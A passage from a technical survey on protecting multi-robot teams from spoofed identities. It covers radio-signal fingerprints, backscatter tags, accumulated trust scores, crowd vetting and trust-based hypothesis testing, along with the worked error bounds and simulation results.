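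One phone starts the test by calling for participants. The phones then broadcast when told to, in a random order, and each phone records the signal strength of each broadcast it receives. Each phone publishes a hash of its readings before the readings themselves, so that a dishonest phone cannot invent its readings after seeing everyone else's. Finally, each phone classifies the names independently, using its own readings and those of the others.

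A liar can easily make its fakes look like separate devices by reporting random numbers. It's much harder to make two honest phones look like one, because the liar would have to report the same difference between them that the judging phone measured, and that phone keeps its readings secret. Liu and colleagues measured how much readings varied between phones that eleven graduate students carried in two offices for fifteen hours. The standard deviation was 7.3 decibels, which makes the difference hard to guess.

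Each phone must still choose which reports to believe. It forms many small groups of observers, works out which names each group's readings mark as fake, and checks whether other supposedly genuine observers would reach the same result. Truthful groups agree with one another, while lies tend to produce contradictions. The phone keeps the classification that excludes the fewest observers. This works if honest devices outnumber the attackers' physical devices, however many names the attackers use and even if they collude. Where attackers may be as numerous as honest devices, the phone can instead choose the classification that finds the most fakes. But in simulations of this rule against the best possible attacker, with fewer than ten honest devices, as in many robot teams, 20% to 50% of the accepted names were fake.

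An attacker could also defeat the comparison by moving between broadcasts. Liu and colleagues therefore had each identity broadcast about 14 times at unpredictable moments, with roughly 10 milliseconds to reply. The judging phone rejects any identity whose signal strength varies too much. Eleven people tested the system with smartphones, and one attacker invented between 4 and 160 identities.

| Place | Fakes caught | Legitimate devices wrongly rejected |
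|---|---|---|
| First office | 99.6% | 3.5% |
| Second office | 100% | 12.3% |
| Cafeteria | 91.4% | 13.4% |
| Outdoor courtyard | 95.9% | 38.9% |

Movement caused all the false detections in the cafeteria and in the courtyard, where participants moved around to keep warm. In the offices, about half of the false detections came from phones that had too few readings from others to be judged. Two honest phones hardly ever looked like one transmitter, so nearly all the errors came from other parts of the test.

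Liu and colleagues accept these losses because many applications need only some of the honest neighbours. A phone storing copies of a file with its neighbours, for example, can choose from the 80% that pass. But a robot team that relies on one particular robot to link its two halves cannot substitute another. Liu and colleagues also assume that most phones stay still for a minute or two at a time, which fits people at desks much better than working robots.

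An attacker that can freely invent identities can make up for a high detection rate by inventing more. At the cafeteria's rate of missed fakes, about 14 of 160 invented identities would go undetected, more than the number of honest people in the group. The method also fails if a phone has fewer than three honest neighbours.

### Tags for robots with one antenna

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation*, objected that spinning is an unnecessary movement and that small robots may have only one antenna. Their system, ScatterID, adds reflections using four backscatter tags carried by the robot. These are lightweight, battery-free circuits that switch between absorbing and reflecting radio waves. The tags take turns reflecting each incoming message, which gives four reflection strengths, each dependent on the distance from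 the sender to that tag.

Dividing the four numbers by the length of the vector they form removes the effect of transmit power. The robot collects ten such sets, one every 0.6 seconds, while all the robots drive around. Two identities on one robot follow the same route and produce almost the same sequence, and a statistical model decides whether two sequences are close enough to come from one robot. In an office and on a rooftop, the system caught 97.6% of fakes and wrongly rejected 5.1% of legitimate robots. When attackers varied their transmit power, dividing out the power raised the share of fakes caught by about 20 percentage points.

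Two attackers can defeat this version by sharing their fake names. Huang, Wang and colleagues tested this with two attackers and four fake names in *Detecting Colluding Sybil Attackers in Robotic Networks using Backscatters* (2020). For every transmission, the attackers split the names at random, two each. Over six seconds, each name seemed to jump between two routes, so no two names matched throughout.

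But at any moment, each attacker was still sending under two names. The new version therefore compares each name with all the others at each moment and finds its closest match. A fake always has a close match, though not always the same one, while a legitimate robot usually has none. A model that combines the votes of 30 decision trees then evaluates the ten closest matches together.

Against the colluding pair, the new version caught 53.7 percentage points more fakes than the old one. Overall, it caught 96.1% of fakes and wrongly rejected 5.7% of legitimate robots. It did slightly worse than the old version against attackers that did not collude, catching 1.3 points fewer fakes, with a false detection rate 0.6 points higher. ScatterID ends the link to any robot it judges fake.

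These results come from easier conditions than a working team would face. Huang and colleagues assume that all robots take different routes, so two honest robots in a convoy could be mistaken for one. The tests involved only two legitimate robots and two attackers at a time. In a larger team, each legitimate robot has more neighbours that might nearly match it at some moment, so false detections would probably rise. For the attacks without collusion, the training and test samples were drawn at random from the same recordings, which tends to overstate how well a model would work in a new building. The tags are simple, but the prototype's radios were laboratory equipment.

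### What several real transmitters can still do

All these methods count transmitters rather than robots, so an attacker that scatters five cheap radios around a warehouse can operate five identities, each with its own genuine fingerprint. Each identity now needs a radio in a separate place, but a radio costs much less than a robot. The 2020 version of ScatterID does not change this, because it relies on each attacking radio sending under at least two identities at once, and here no two identities share a radio.

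A camera can make it more expensive to fake several robots with several radios. Five small radios on the floor would not pass for five drones under the body check that Mahesh and colleagues simulated. An attacker can still pass that check by placing a fake 0.3 metres from a real drone, so that the camera sees a body. A radio measurement could expose that fake, because its messages would come from the attacker's direction. A camera can in turn separate two honest robots that stand in line in open air and share a radio fingerprint.

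An attacker may not need separate devices. Liu and colleagues note that the channel changes completely over half a wavelength, about 6 cm for common Wi-Fi, so two antennas on one robot can look like two senders to a method based on signal strength. Spatial fingerprints are more robust, because antennas 20 cm apart on a robot 5 metres away differ in direction by only about 2 degrees. But an attacker that controls each antenna separately can combine them to send a beam at one wall under one name and at another wall under the next, so that the two fingerprints show different paths. Similarity is a product over the peaks, so one mismatched peak can be enough to make two names look unrelated. Gil and colleagues assumed in their tests that each attacker had one antenna.

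Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such control would defeat their method even if every observer were honest. They set it aside because ordinary Wi-Fi adapters did not give software that control, and because spreading special hardware over a large network would cost too much. That argument is weaker for a robot team, which an attacker can target with a single special radio.

### Newer radios

The fingerprint tests ran on the Intel 5300, a Wi-Fi card for which researchers had written software to read the channel. *Enabling Motion-Induced WiFi-CSI Sensing in Multi-Robot Systems* (Dijkstra, Jadhav and colleagues, October 2026) describes that card as increasingly hard to obtain. The best-known toolkit for measuring direction by moving a robot, the WiFi Sensor for Robotics, still depends on it. With this toolkit, the robot doesn't need to spin. It can follow almost any route that covers about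 12 cm or more, and the other robot can move too.

Dijkstra and colleagues built a simulator so that such research could be done without the old card. In simulation, the typical error in position was 0.42 metres, close to the 0.50 metres that an earlier study measured with real robots. The error fell to 0.05 metres when the simulated robots knew their true positions, so most of it came from robots misjudging their own movement. The simulator leaves out the extra peaks that reflections cause, so it cannot show how well reflections separate robots in line. The experiments measure direction and position but do not include fake identities.

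The clocks in two radios never agree exactly. The toolkit cancels the difference by combining each robot's measurement of the other's signal, so half of the data comes from the robot under suspicion, which could falsify it. Taking the ratio of the signals at two antennas on one listener removes the need for that robot's data, because both antennas share a clock.

Other recent work on Wi-Fi mostly addresses how to recognise a known device. *CSI-RFF* (2026) looks for traces that small hardware imperfections leave in the channel measurements. In its tests, a robot carried 15 Wi-Fi cards from three manufacturers, one at a time, towards a door that was to open only for approved devices. Hardware traces could in principle separate two honest robots that stand in line, since each has its own card. But the tests used the older 802.11n standard, and they needed a laboratory radio as the listener because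 existing tools could not read the channel from short acknowledgement packets. *Channel Prediction-Based Physical Layer Authentication under Consecutive Spoofing Attacks* (2026) predicts how a moving device's channel should change, so that the listener still has a reference despite a run of forged packets.

802.11bf, the newest standard in this group, lets Wi-Fi devices use their signals for sensing. *Backward-Compatible Tag-Based PHY Authentication for Secure WLAN Sensing* (Zerrari, Bendaimi and Arslan, 2026) proposes hiding a secret pattern in the signals that devices use to measure the channel. In simulation, receivers authenticated signals correctly 95% of the time when the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, and receivers without the pattern lost only a little accuracy. However, the scheme again requires distributing secrets, and a compromised robot that holds the secret could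 add the pattern to signals it sends under any name.

Newer Wi-Fi may also help attackers. In beamforming, a transmitter with several antennas aims its signal at a receiver, using a report on the channel that the receiver sends back. *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security* (2026) treats these reports as an opening for attacks on systems that authenticate devices by their channel. Such systems depend on outsiders being unable to learn the channel between two other devices, but the reports describe that channel.

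## Collecting enough evidence before judging a neighbour

A robot that judges a neighbour from one radio measurement will sometimes be wrong. But team members keep sending messages, and the robot can measure each one. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) shows how a robot can combine many unreliable measurements into a reliable verdict, and how long this takes.

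### Adding up the observations

Each message gives the robot a trust observation α, and an α of 1/2 is no evidence either way. The robot therefore subtracts 1/2 from each observation and keeps a running sum, the accumulated trust β:

β = (α₁ − ½) + (α₂ − ½) + (α₃ − ½) + …

An agent trusts a neighbour while β is zero or more, that is, while the average observation so far is at least 1/2. It ignores the neighbour while β is negative.

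Suppose the first six observations of a neighbour are 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The sum after each observation is 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.4, −0.1 and 0.3. The robot therefore trusts the neighbour for two messages, ignores it for three and then trusts it again. It decides again after every message, so it can always reverse an earlier decision.

### How many observations are enough

The method works only if the observations are right on average, meaning that they average more than 1/2 for legitimate neighbours and less than 1/2 for malicious ones. Yemini and colleagues also assume that the observations are independent, so an error in one does not make an error in the next more likely. If E is the distance between the average observation and 1/2, the probability that β has the wrong sign after t + 1 observations is at most

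exp(−2E²(t + 1))

*Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which observations averaged 0.6 for legitimate vehicles and 3/7, or about 0.43, for malicious ones. About 35% of observations of legitimate vehicles and 40% of observations of malicious ones pointed the wrong way, so a single observation was poor evidence. With these averages, the bound falls below 1% after 231 observations of a legitimate neighbour and 452 of a malicious one.

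The number depends heavily on the quality of the sensor. Halving E quadruples the number of observations needed.

| Average observation of a legitimate neighbour | E | Observations until the bound is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 26 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 58 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 231 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 922 |

If a neighbour sends ten messages a second and each gives an observation, 231 observations take 23 seconds and 452 take 45. A robot that has to spin to measure a spatial fingerprint gets only one observation per spin, so at ten seconds a spin, 231 observations would take almost 39 minutes. But fingerprints are much better evidence. If they averaged 0.9 for legitimate robots, 15 spins, or two and a half minutes, would be enough.

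These are worst-case figures. The bound uses only the average and the fact that every observation lies between 0 and 1, so it must cover even the most variable observations with that average. The observations that Ballotta and colleagues simulated vary less, and a standard approximation gives an error of 1% after about 40 observations of a legitimate neighbour (about 4 seconds) and about 95 of a malicious one (about 10 seconds).

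Yemini and colleagues derive a tighter bound for sensors whose variance is known, and their simulations show how loose the basic bound can be. Observations in these simulations averaged 0.55 for legitimate robots and 0.45 for malicious ones. After 150 observations, the basic bound guaranteed only that the error was below 47%, but the attackers already had a negligible effect on the team.

In another respect the 1% is too optimistic, because it applies to one neighbour at one moment. If eight legitimate robots and six spoofed identities can all hear one another, each legitimate robot judges 13 neighbours. The team may want all 104 verdicts to be right and stay right. Yemini and colleagues bound the probability of any wrong verdict by adding the bounds for all neighbours and all later moments. With averages of 0.6 and 3/7, this total falls below 1% after 1,281 observations of each neighbour,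 or a little over two minutes at ten messages a second.

### Watching first, then averaging

Yemini and colleagues build these verdicts into a consensus protocol.

1. During an observation window of fixed length, every robot only collects trust observations and leaves its own value unchanged.
2. When the window ends, each robot starts averaging its value with those of the neighbours whose β is zero or more. All trusted neighbours get the same weight, which the designer can limit, and the robot's own value gets the rest.
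3. The robots keep observing, so a neighbour can lose or regain its place in the average in any round.

The robots wait because averaging cannot undo an early mistake. If the four robots in the heading example trust the attacker only in the first round, they stay at 18.4 degrees instead of returning to 13, because they no longer have their original headings.

In the simulations, 15 legitimate robots faced up to 30 malicious ones, each able to send messages to every legitimate robot. In that network, the classical results, which rely only on the messages' content, guarantee protection against no more than two attackers. Yemini and colleagues tried windows of up to 150 observations. With a window of 100, even 30 attackers had little effect on the result.

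The simulations covered two kinds of attack. In one, the attackers all sent the most extreme value allowed. In the other, they sent values close to the honest robots' average and gradually pulled it away. A rule that discards outliers would catch the first attack easily but could miss the second. A long enough observation window defeated both, because the robots judged a neighbour by its radio signal, not by the value it sent.

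### Why wrong verdicts eventually stop

The bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor with each observation, so the bounds for all future observations add up to a finite number. For a legitimate neighbour with an average of 0.6, the expected number of messages after which a robot misjudges it is at most 50, however long the two work together. For a malicious neighbour with an average of 3/7, it is at most 98. Since the expected number of wrong verdicts is finite, with probability one they eventually stop for every neighbour, and from then on the whole team judges everyone correctly.

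This holds even when attackers outnumber honest robots, because each robot judges each neighbour on that neighbour's own record rather than by vote, so fakes cannot improve one another's records. More fakes do mean more neighbours to judge correctly, so the last error will probably come later. The honest robots also need a path to one another that does not run through an attacker.

### Choosing the length of the window

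Ideally, the window would end just after the last wrong verdict. But Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2022) point out in *Resilient Distributed Optimization for Multi-Agent Cyberphysical Systems* that no robot can tell when it has made its last error. That depends on observations it has not yet made, so it can never be certain that it has classified even one neighbour correctly. A designer can calculate a cautious window length from the bound, but must know how good the observations will be and how many fakes there will be.

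Ballotta and colleagues tested what happens when the window is too short. They simulated two platoons of ten vehicles each that merged and had to agree on a speed between 0 and 40, while ten malicious vehicles all sent 40. A run counted as a failure if the vehicles ended up more than 0.1 away from the nominal consensus. When the window closed before the last wrong verdict, the run almost always failed. With a window of 200 observations, the average error was 0.14 over all runs and 4.1 over the failed runs, which suggests that only about 3% of runs failed.

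A longer window would have prevented more failures, but merging vehicles can't wait long. At ten messages a second, 200 observations take 20 seconds, in which a vehicle at 90 km/h travels 500 metres. Ballotta and colleagues add that the window requires accurate synchronisation, because all the robots should start averaging at the same time. They propose dropping the window and letting robots gradually rely more on their neighbours as evidence accumulates. Robots can also shorten the wait by sharing their observations.

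Some tasks don't need a window. The robots in Yemini and colleagues' 2022 work look for the solution with the lowest total cost to the team, such as the best place for a shared charging station. Each robot knows its own costs throughout and keeps adjusting the joint answer to them, so the effect of early mistakes fades. The robots reach the true optimum even if they start with no observations, although a window speeds this up. A window therefore matters most when the robots' starting values are the only record of their preferences, as with the four headings.

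The window also protects only against fakes present when the team starts. In the simulations by Ballotta and colleagues, 40% of first observations of a malicious vehicle were above 1/2. If six new fake names appeared after the window closed, a robot would trust two or three of them on their first message. A safer rule would give each neighbour its own window, starting with its first message.

### Cy-trust and its other sources

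Trust observations can also come from sources other than radio signals. Gil, Yemini and colleagues (2025) named the general idea "cy-trust" in *How Physicality Enables Cy-Trust*. *Do You Trust Me?*, an article from Harvard SEAS, Gil's engineering school, describes cy-trust as a measure of how much one robot or vehicle should trust another, or a stream of data, when it makes a decision. The score, from 0 to 1, determines how strongly the information should influence the decision.

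Cameras, lidar (which measures distances with laser light), radar and GPS can provide such scores. If a car reports that it is 20 metres ahead, a following car can look for it with its camera or lidar. Similarly, a robot that can see a doorway can score a neighbour's claim to be in it. The score can also reflect context, network behaviour and past experience. Harvard SEAS describes laboratory tests in which one group of robots tried to agree on a heading while another attacked them with fake identities. The robots under attack still used the wireless signal to score their neighbours, and over time they learned which ones to ignore.

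Attackers can deceive these other sensors too. As Gil and colleagues noted in a 2023 draft of the survey, an attacker can override a GPS receiver by sending it a stronger signal than the satellites do, and researchers have made lidar misjudge the distance between two vehicles. Combining sensors still helps, because a trick that works on lidar is unlikely to change the direction of a radio signal.

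Ballotta and colleagues assume that no robot can manipulate the observations that others make of its messages. This is plausible for a radio with one simple antenna, but much less so for a score based on past behaviour, because the sender can choose how it behaves.

### Observations that repeat one another

If a robot and its neighbour both stand still in an unchanging room, the radio waves take the same paths every time. Receiver noise still varies from message to message, but any error caused by the room repeats, so a hundred messages may contain little more information than one. Yemini and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that independence may fail when the robots and their surroundings are perfectly static, but consider this case uncommon. It may be common for robots that park to provide a wireless connection or wait in a warehouse for their next job.

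Sending messages faster does not solve this problem. If the surroundings change enough to give an independent observation only once a second, collecting 231 of them takes almost four minutes, whether the neighbour sends ten messages a second or a thousand. A robot that counts every message will greatly overestimate its evidence. It can avoid this by counting a new observation only after it or its neighbour has moved.

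Mild dependence between observations is less harmful. The 2022 paper shows that, under some further conditions, verdicts can still eventually become and stay correct when observations depend on one another. Roughly, whatever the robot has observed so far, its next observation must still favour the correct verdict on average. An error that persists while the robots stay still violates this condition.

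### An attacker that behaves well at first

The guarantees assume that the same members are malicious throughout. An attacker can get around them by behaving well at first. Suppose that observations of a robot average 0.6 while it behaves well and 3/7 once it attacks. After ten minutes of good behaviour at ten messages a second, its β is about 600. During the attack, β falls by an average of 1/14 per message, so the robot's neighbours keep trusting it for another 8,400 messages, or 14 minutes. After an hour of good behaviour, they would keep trusting it for 84 minutes. A longer observation window doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can wait until the window ends.

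An attacker can use the same trick with spoofed identities. They could start with five radios in five places, build up a good record for five names, and then send messages under all five names from a single robot.

An attacker can also mix good and bad behaviour. If the score reflects a member's conduct and the averages are again 0.6 and 3/7, an attacker that misbehaves in half of its messages averages about 0.51 overall, so members following the rule would trust it forever.

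The sum keeps every past observation, which also harms legitimate robots. If a legitimate robot stands in line with an attacker for one minute and its observations drop to 0.05, its β falls by 270. If it had no earlier record and its observations then averaged 0.6, it would need 2,700 more messages, or four and a half minutes, before its neighbour trusted it again.

A designer could limit both effects by keeping β between −5 and 5. An attacker with a perfect record would then lose its neighbours' trust about 70 messages after it turned, and the robot that had stood in line would recover after about 50. However, wrong verdicts would no longer stop for good, because a long enough run of bad luck could always push a legitimate neighbour's sum below zero. The designer has to choose between a guarantee that holds only if no neighbour changes its behaviour and a faster reaction with occasional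 errors. *Resilience in Multi-Robot Coordination*, an overview from Gil's REACT Lab, describes detection methods for surveillance teams in which robots can join or leave at any time and legitimate ones can turn malicious.

### A sensor that is wrong about one neighbour

More evidence does not help if the observations of a particular neighbour are wrong on average. Suppose a legitimate robot misjudges its own position, so its reported position never matches the direction of its signal and the observations of it average 0.4. After 100 messages its β is about −10, and after 1,000 it is about −100. The bound now limits the probability that the robot's neighbour judges it correctly, which falls below 1% after 231 observations. Averages can differ from one neighbour to the next, as Yemini and colleagues note in the 2022 paper, but each has to be on the correct side of 1/2, so a good average over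 the whole team is not enough.

This makes it hard to predict from published error rates how much accumulation will help. In the spinning-robot tests, for example, the false detection rate against a stationary attacker was 3.0%. If every legitimate robot has a 3% chance of failing each measurement, a few more measurements will practically eliminate the errors. If 3% of robots fail every measurement because of where they stand or errors in their position estimates, accumulation will never fix the errors, and each new message will make the judging robot more certain of a false verdict. The 3.0% probably represents a single client, so the tests cannot distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would have to measure the same pairs of robots many times and report the average for each pair.

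Some consistent errors are easy to correct by moving the dividing line. The 2022 paper notes that the line need not be 1/2, as long as legitimate neighbours average above it and malicious ones below. If a sensor gave legitimate robots an average of 0.45 and fakes 0.2, a designer who found this in testing could set the line at 0.3. Moving the line also changes how quickly the robot recognises each kind of neighbour. With averages of 0.6 and 3/7, a line at 1/2 requires 231 observations for legitimate neighbours and 452 for malicious ones, while a line halfway between the averages would require 314 for either kind.

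Changing the threshold cannot separate a legitimate neighbour from a fake that scores just as low. Moving helps if the error comes from the two robots' relative position, but not if the neighbour is wrong about its own position. In that case, a camera could show that the neighbour is real by seeing its body where the signal comes from.

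## Combining the judgements of several robots

When a robot's radio evidence about a neighbour is wrong, another robot's evidence may be right, because many of these errors depend on where the listener stands. If robot A mistakes a legitimate robot for a fake because that robot and an attacker lie in the same direction from A, robot B, a few metres to the side, can correct the mistake. Asking other robots also saves time, because A has less evidence to collect itself.

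But fakes can answer too. Suppose A asks five neighbours whether another robot is legitimate and follows the majority. If all five are honest and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are right is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.942

If robot A takes the majority answer of five neighbours, each independently right 80% of the time, its error falls from 20% to about 6%. If one of the five always gives the wrong answer, at least three of the other four must be right, which happens 82% of the time, so a single liar removes nearly all the benefit. With two liars, all three honest neighbours must be right, and the chance falls to 0.8³, or 51%. A would do much better to ask one honest neighbour, or nobody. With three liars, the majority is always wrong, and one attacker can supply all three by inventing identities.

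### Voting only with trusted neighbours

Crowd vetting, the method of Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues, reduces this problem by letting each robot choose its voters. It has three phases.

1. Every robot broadcasts a fixed number of messages. Each listener forms an interim opinion of each sender from its accumulated trust.
2. Every robot broadcasts its list of interim opinions to its neighbours.
3. To judge neighbour J, robot A looks only at the lists of robots that it trusts itself and that can also hear J. If at least as many of them trust J as distrust it, A trusts J. Otherwise A ignores J's messages from then on.

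A's own opinion counts as one vote. J also votes for itself if A's interim opinion of J is favourable, because the method treats every robot as its own neighbour. A tie counts in J's favour.

We can calculate the effect of choosing voters in the small team above by assuming that A and its neighbours are each right 80% of the time about whom to trust, that all errors are independent, and that liars always vote the wrong way. The table separates liars that are spoofed identities, which A correctly distrusts 80% of the time, from hidden adversaries, which A trusts 80% of the time because their radio signals look genuine.

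| How A judges J | Legitimate J kept | Fake J caught |
|---|---|---|
| A's own opinion only | 80% | 80% |
| Crowd vetting, five honest neighbours | 97% | 86% |
| Everyone votes, two of the five lie | 82% | 41% |
| Crowd vetting, the two liars are spoofed identities | 92% | 72% |
| Crowd vetting, the two liars are hidden adversaries | 82% | 49% |

With two spoofed identities, choosing which robots vote reduces false detections from 20% to about 8%, but A misses more fakes than it would alone. The tie rule and the suspect's own vote both make the method more likely to keep members. Two hidden adversaries do far more damage, because the radio check cannot exclude them from the vote.

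### How many rounds the team needs

A's opinions improve as it hears more messages, and voting then corrects the errors that remain. Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues proved how many rounds are enough, where a round is the time in which every robot broadcasts once. The answer depends mainly on a number they call τ. For each legitimate robot and each of its neighbours, count the legitimate robots that can hear both, including the two themselves if they are legitimate, and subtract the hidden adversaries that can hear both. The smallest result in the network is τ. The sufficient number of rounds is

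ln(2LN ÷ (δE²τ)) ÷ (τE²) + ln(30.3 × d ÷ τ) ÷ E² + 1

with the sum rounded up. L is the number of legitimate robots, N the number of all identities, d the largest number of neighbours that a legitimate robot has, and δ the accepted chance of an error. E is again the distance between the average observation and 1/2.

The first term accounts for the risk of an error somewhere in the team, and it shrinks as τ grows because more honest voters contribute. The second depends on the sensor and on the ratio of d to τ. If a team grows but keeps the same mix of legitimate and malicious members, that ratio doesn't change, so the number of rounds stops depending on the team's size. The number of spoofed identities appears only inside logarithms, so doubling it adds only a few rounds when the sensor is good.

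Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues illustrated this with teams in which everyone hears everyone and E is 1/3. For every ten legitimate robots there are five hidden adversaries and 100 detectable attackers and fakes. The table shows how many rounds the team needs for at least a 50% chance that every verdict is right. The last column is calculated from the formula, with d counting only legitimate neighbours, as in their example.

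| Legitimate robots | Rounds without sharing opinions | Rounds with crowd vetting | Rounds by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 10 | 55 |
| 100 | 32 | 7 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 43 | 6 | 39 |

Without sharing judgements, each robot has to judge every identity correctly by itself, so the number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the team's size. Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues proved that no method without sharing can avoid this. The formula is very conservative, giving more than five times as many rounds as crowd vetting needed.

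Hidden adversaries increase the number of rounds much more than spoofed identities do, because each one reduces τ. In the team with 100 legitimate robots, the formula gives 40 rounds for 50 hidden adversaries, 65 for 90, and 211 for 99. If hidden adversaries outnumber the legitimate robots that can hear both A and J, τ is negative, and A can do no better than guess whether to trust J.

A real team knows neither τ nor the number of attackers. It could use a bound that depends only on E and the number of identities, but for the smallest team in the table that bound is about 1,250 rounds. Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues suggest that the robots start with a small estimate, act on the resulting verdicts, and keep doubling the estimate in the background. The verdicts improve with time, and the robots can use them to work out which members are actually connected, so invented members do not make the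 network look better connected than it is.

### A flock that follows a moving target

Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of 13 robots that had to surround and follow a target. The target moved at 2 metres per second, and the robots could reach 4.5. Each robot steered towards the target, matched its neighbours' speeds and moved away from neighbours that came too close. An attacker can exploit this last rule, because robots move away more strongly from closer neighbours, and a spoofed identity can claim a position right beside a legitimate robot.

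Ten seconds into the run, an attacker took over three robots, and each of them invented a fake robot next to the closest legitimate one. The six then slowly pushed the legitimate robots away from the target. With crowd vetting, the flock rejected the fakes in time and never lost the target, which could otherwise escape. The legitimate robots still had to avoid the bodies of the three hacked robots, but these were too few to block the way.

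A faster attack would have left very little time to recover. With this simulation's settings, the flock is sure to recover only while its centre is within 1.5 metres of the target. It normally trails by 0.67 metres, which leaves 0.83 metres to spare. Attackers driving the flock backwards at its top speed would widen the gap by 6.5 metres per second and use up that distance in 0.13 seconds. To complete ten rounds in that time, every robot would have to broadcast nearly 80 times a second. A Wi-Fi radio can do this, but a listener that has to spin for each measurement could not keep up. The successful run therefore shows recovery from a slow attack, with simulated trust observations.

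### Robots that meet by chance

Crowd vetting assumes that each robot keeps the same neighbours. Patrolling robots meet different teammates as they move, so a robot may have heard from one teammate a hundred times and from another twice. *Dynamic Crowd Vetting* (Cavorsi, Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to such teams. It divides the area into sites and lets robots observe each other only when they are at the same one. At each step, a legitimate robot stays where it is with probability one half and otherwise moves to a randomly chosen adjacent site.

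A robot that works alone has to meet every other robot many times before it can trust them. If it has not met one often enough when time runs out, it distrusts that robot by default. This stops an attacker from gaining trust by avoiding it, but it also makes it reject legitimate robots that happened to be elsewhere.

In dynamic crowd vetting, the robots end this stage much earlier, when each has judged most of the team correctly but probably not all of it. They keep moving and collect the opinions of the robots they meet and trust. Finally, each takes a majority vote on every member of the team, so it can trust a robot it has hardly met.

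Cavorsi and colleagues proved that the vote is right about everyone if

1 > 3a + b + c

where a is the largest share of legitimate robots that any legitimate robot wrongly distrusts, and c the largest share that it fails to meet in the second stage. The remaining quantity, b, is the largest number of malicious robots that any legitimate robot wrongly trusts, divided by the number of legitimate robots. Their proof uses a = 0.2, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, which add up to 0.9.

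In a team with ten legitimate robots, this means that A may wrongly distrust two of them, two others may be wrong about J, and A may fail to meet one. At least five legitimate robots then give A the right answer, and at most four robots that A trusts, two legitimate and two malicious, give the wrong one. The right answer therefore wins, even if every malicious robot accuses a legitimate J. One more malicious voter would make the vote five against five and remove the guarantee.

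When robots share opinions, the time they need to find all the attackers does not grow with the team, provided the share of malicious robots stays the same. For robots that work alone, it grows with the logarithm of the team's size, and by the formula of Cavorsi and colleagues a team of 128 needs two to three times as long as a team of four. They simulated teams of 4 to 128 robots, half of them malicious, on nine sites, with four layouts and 100 runs for each team size. Robots that shared opinions found all the attackers considerably sooner in every layout, and in two layouts larger teams finished slightly sooner than smaller ones. The advantage of sharing grew with the size of the team, the number of sites and the share of legitimate robots.

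The claim about speed rests on the simulations, because the constants in the proof are enormous. With observations that average 0.6 for legitimate robots and 0.4 for malicious ones, and half of a team of 32 malicious, the formulas require about 590 observations of each robot without sharing and about 73,000 with it. The proof therefore guarantees a saving only for teams far larger than anyone could build. The simulated times are also the shortest possible, since each run stopped as soon as every verdict was correct. A real team cannot tell when that happens, so it would have to continue for longer. The journal version, *quasi-Dynamic Crowd Vetting* (Cavorsi, Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues, 2025), still reports a constant detection time.

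### One station that hears every report

In some teams, every robot reports to a central station, which can weigh all the evidence at once. Cavorsi, Akgün and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing with Malicious Robots*, studied a station that has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a road is congested. Each robot sends one answer, and the station gets one trust observation of each robot from that robot's radio signal. It must decide immediately, without collecting more evidence.

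The two-stage approach starts with the station deciding which robots to believe. For each robot, it calculates how probable the trust observation would be if the robot were legitimate, and divides this by how probable the observation would be if the robot were malicious. It believes the robot if the ratio exceeds a threshold. In the second stage, it weights the answers of the robots it believes according to how often legitimate robots make each kind of mistake.

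In the traffic experiment described below, legitimate robots reported traffic on 8% of clear roads and missed it on 21% of congested ones. A report of traffic therefore multiplies the odds of congestion by 0.79 ÷ 0.08, or 9.9, and a report of a clear road divides them by 0.92 ÷ 0.21, or 4.4. Before any reports, the odds of congestion were 0.36 to 0.64, or 0.55. If the station believes two robots, and one reports traffic and the other a clear road, the odds become 0.55 × 9.9 ÷ 4.4, about 1.2, and the station decides there is traffic. A second report of a clear road lowers the odds to about 0.3 and reverses the decision.

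If the first-stage threshold is too high, the station discards true reports from legitimate robots, and if it is too low, the station accepts false ones. To set the threshold, the station needs to know the largest share of attackers it may face. It then picks the value that minimises its chance of a wrong answer in the worst case. Cavorsi and colleagues proved that the worst case occurs when the share of attackers is at that maximum and they always lie.

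When there are too many attackers, the best threshold rejects every report, and the station decides from the prior odds alone. In the experiment, the radio check approved 83.5% of observations of legitimate robots and 16.9% of those of malicious ones. At these rates, an approved robot is more likely to be wrong than right once more than about 78% of all identities are malicious and always lie. With fewer attackers, the station's error falls at least exponentially as the team grows, provided it accepts reports from legitimate robots far more often than from malicious ones.

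The station can use the adversarial generalised likelihood ratio test, or A-GLRT, without knowing how many attackers there are. It first assumes that there is traffic and looks for the combination of attackers and lying rate that best fits all the answers and trust observations. It then does the same assuming that the road is clear, and compares the two fits, taking the prior odds into account.

The test can correct a false detection because the robots' answers now help to identify the attackers. Suppose a legitimate robot fails the radio check but reports traffic, and the station is testing the hypothesis that there is traffic and attackers always lie. Under this hypothesis, a legitimate robot would do both with probability 0.165 × 0.79, or 13%, and an attacker would never report traffic, so the station counts the robot as legitimate.

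Trying every possible set of attackers would take too long for a large team, since 50 robots allow about 10¹⁵ sets. Cavorsi and colleagues avoid this by noticing that the best lying rate is always the number of lies divided by the number of suspected attackers, a fraction such as 2/5. With N robots, there are at most about N² such fractions, and the station can classify the robots one at a time for each fraction. For 50 robots, that takes about 125,000 comparisons for each of the two assumptions.

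### The traffic experiment

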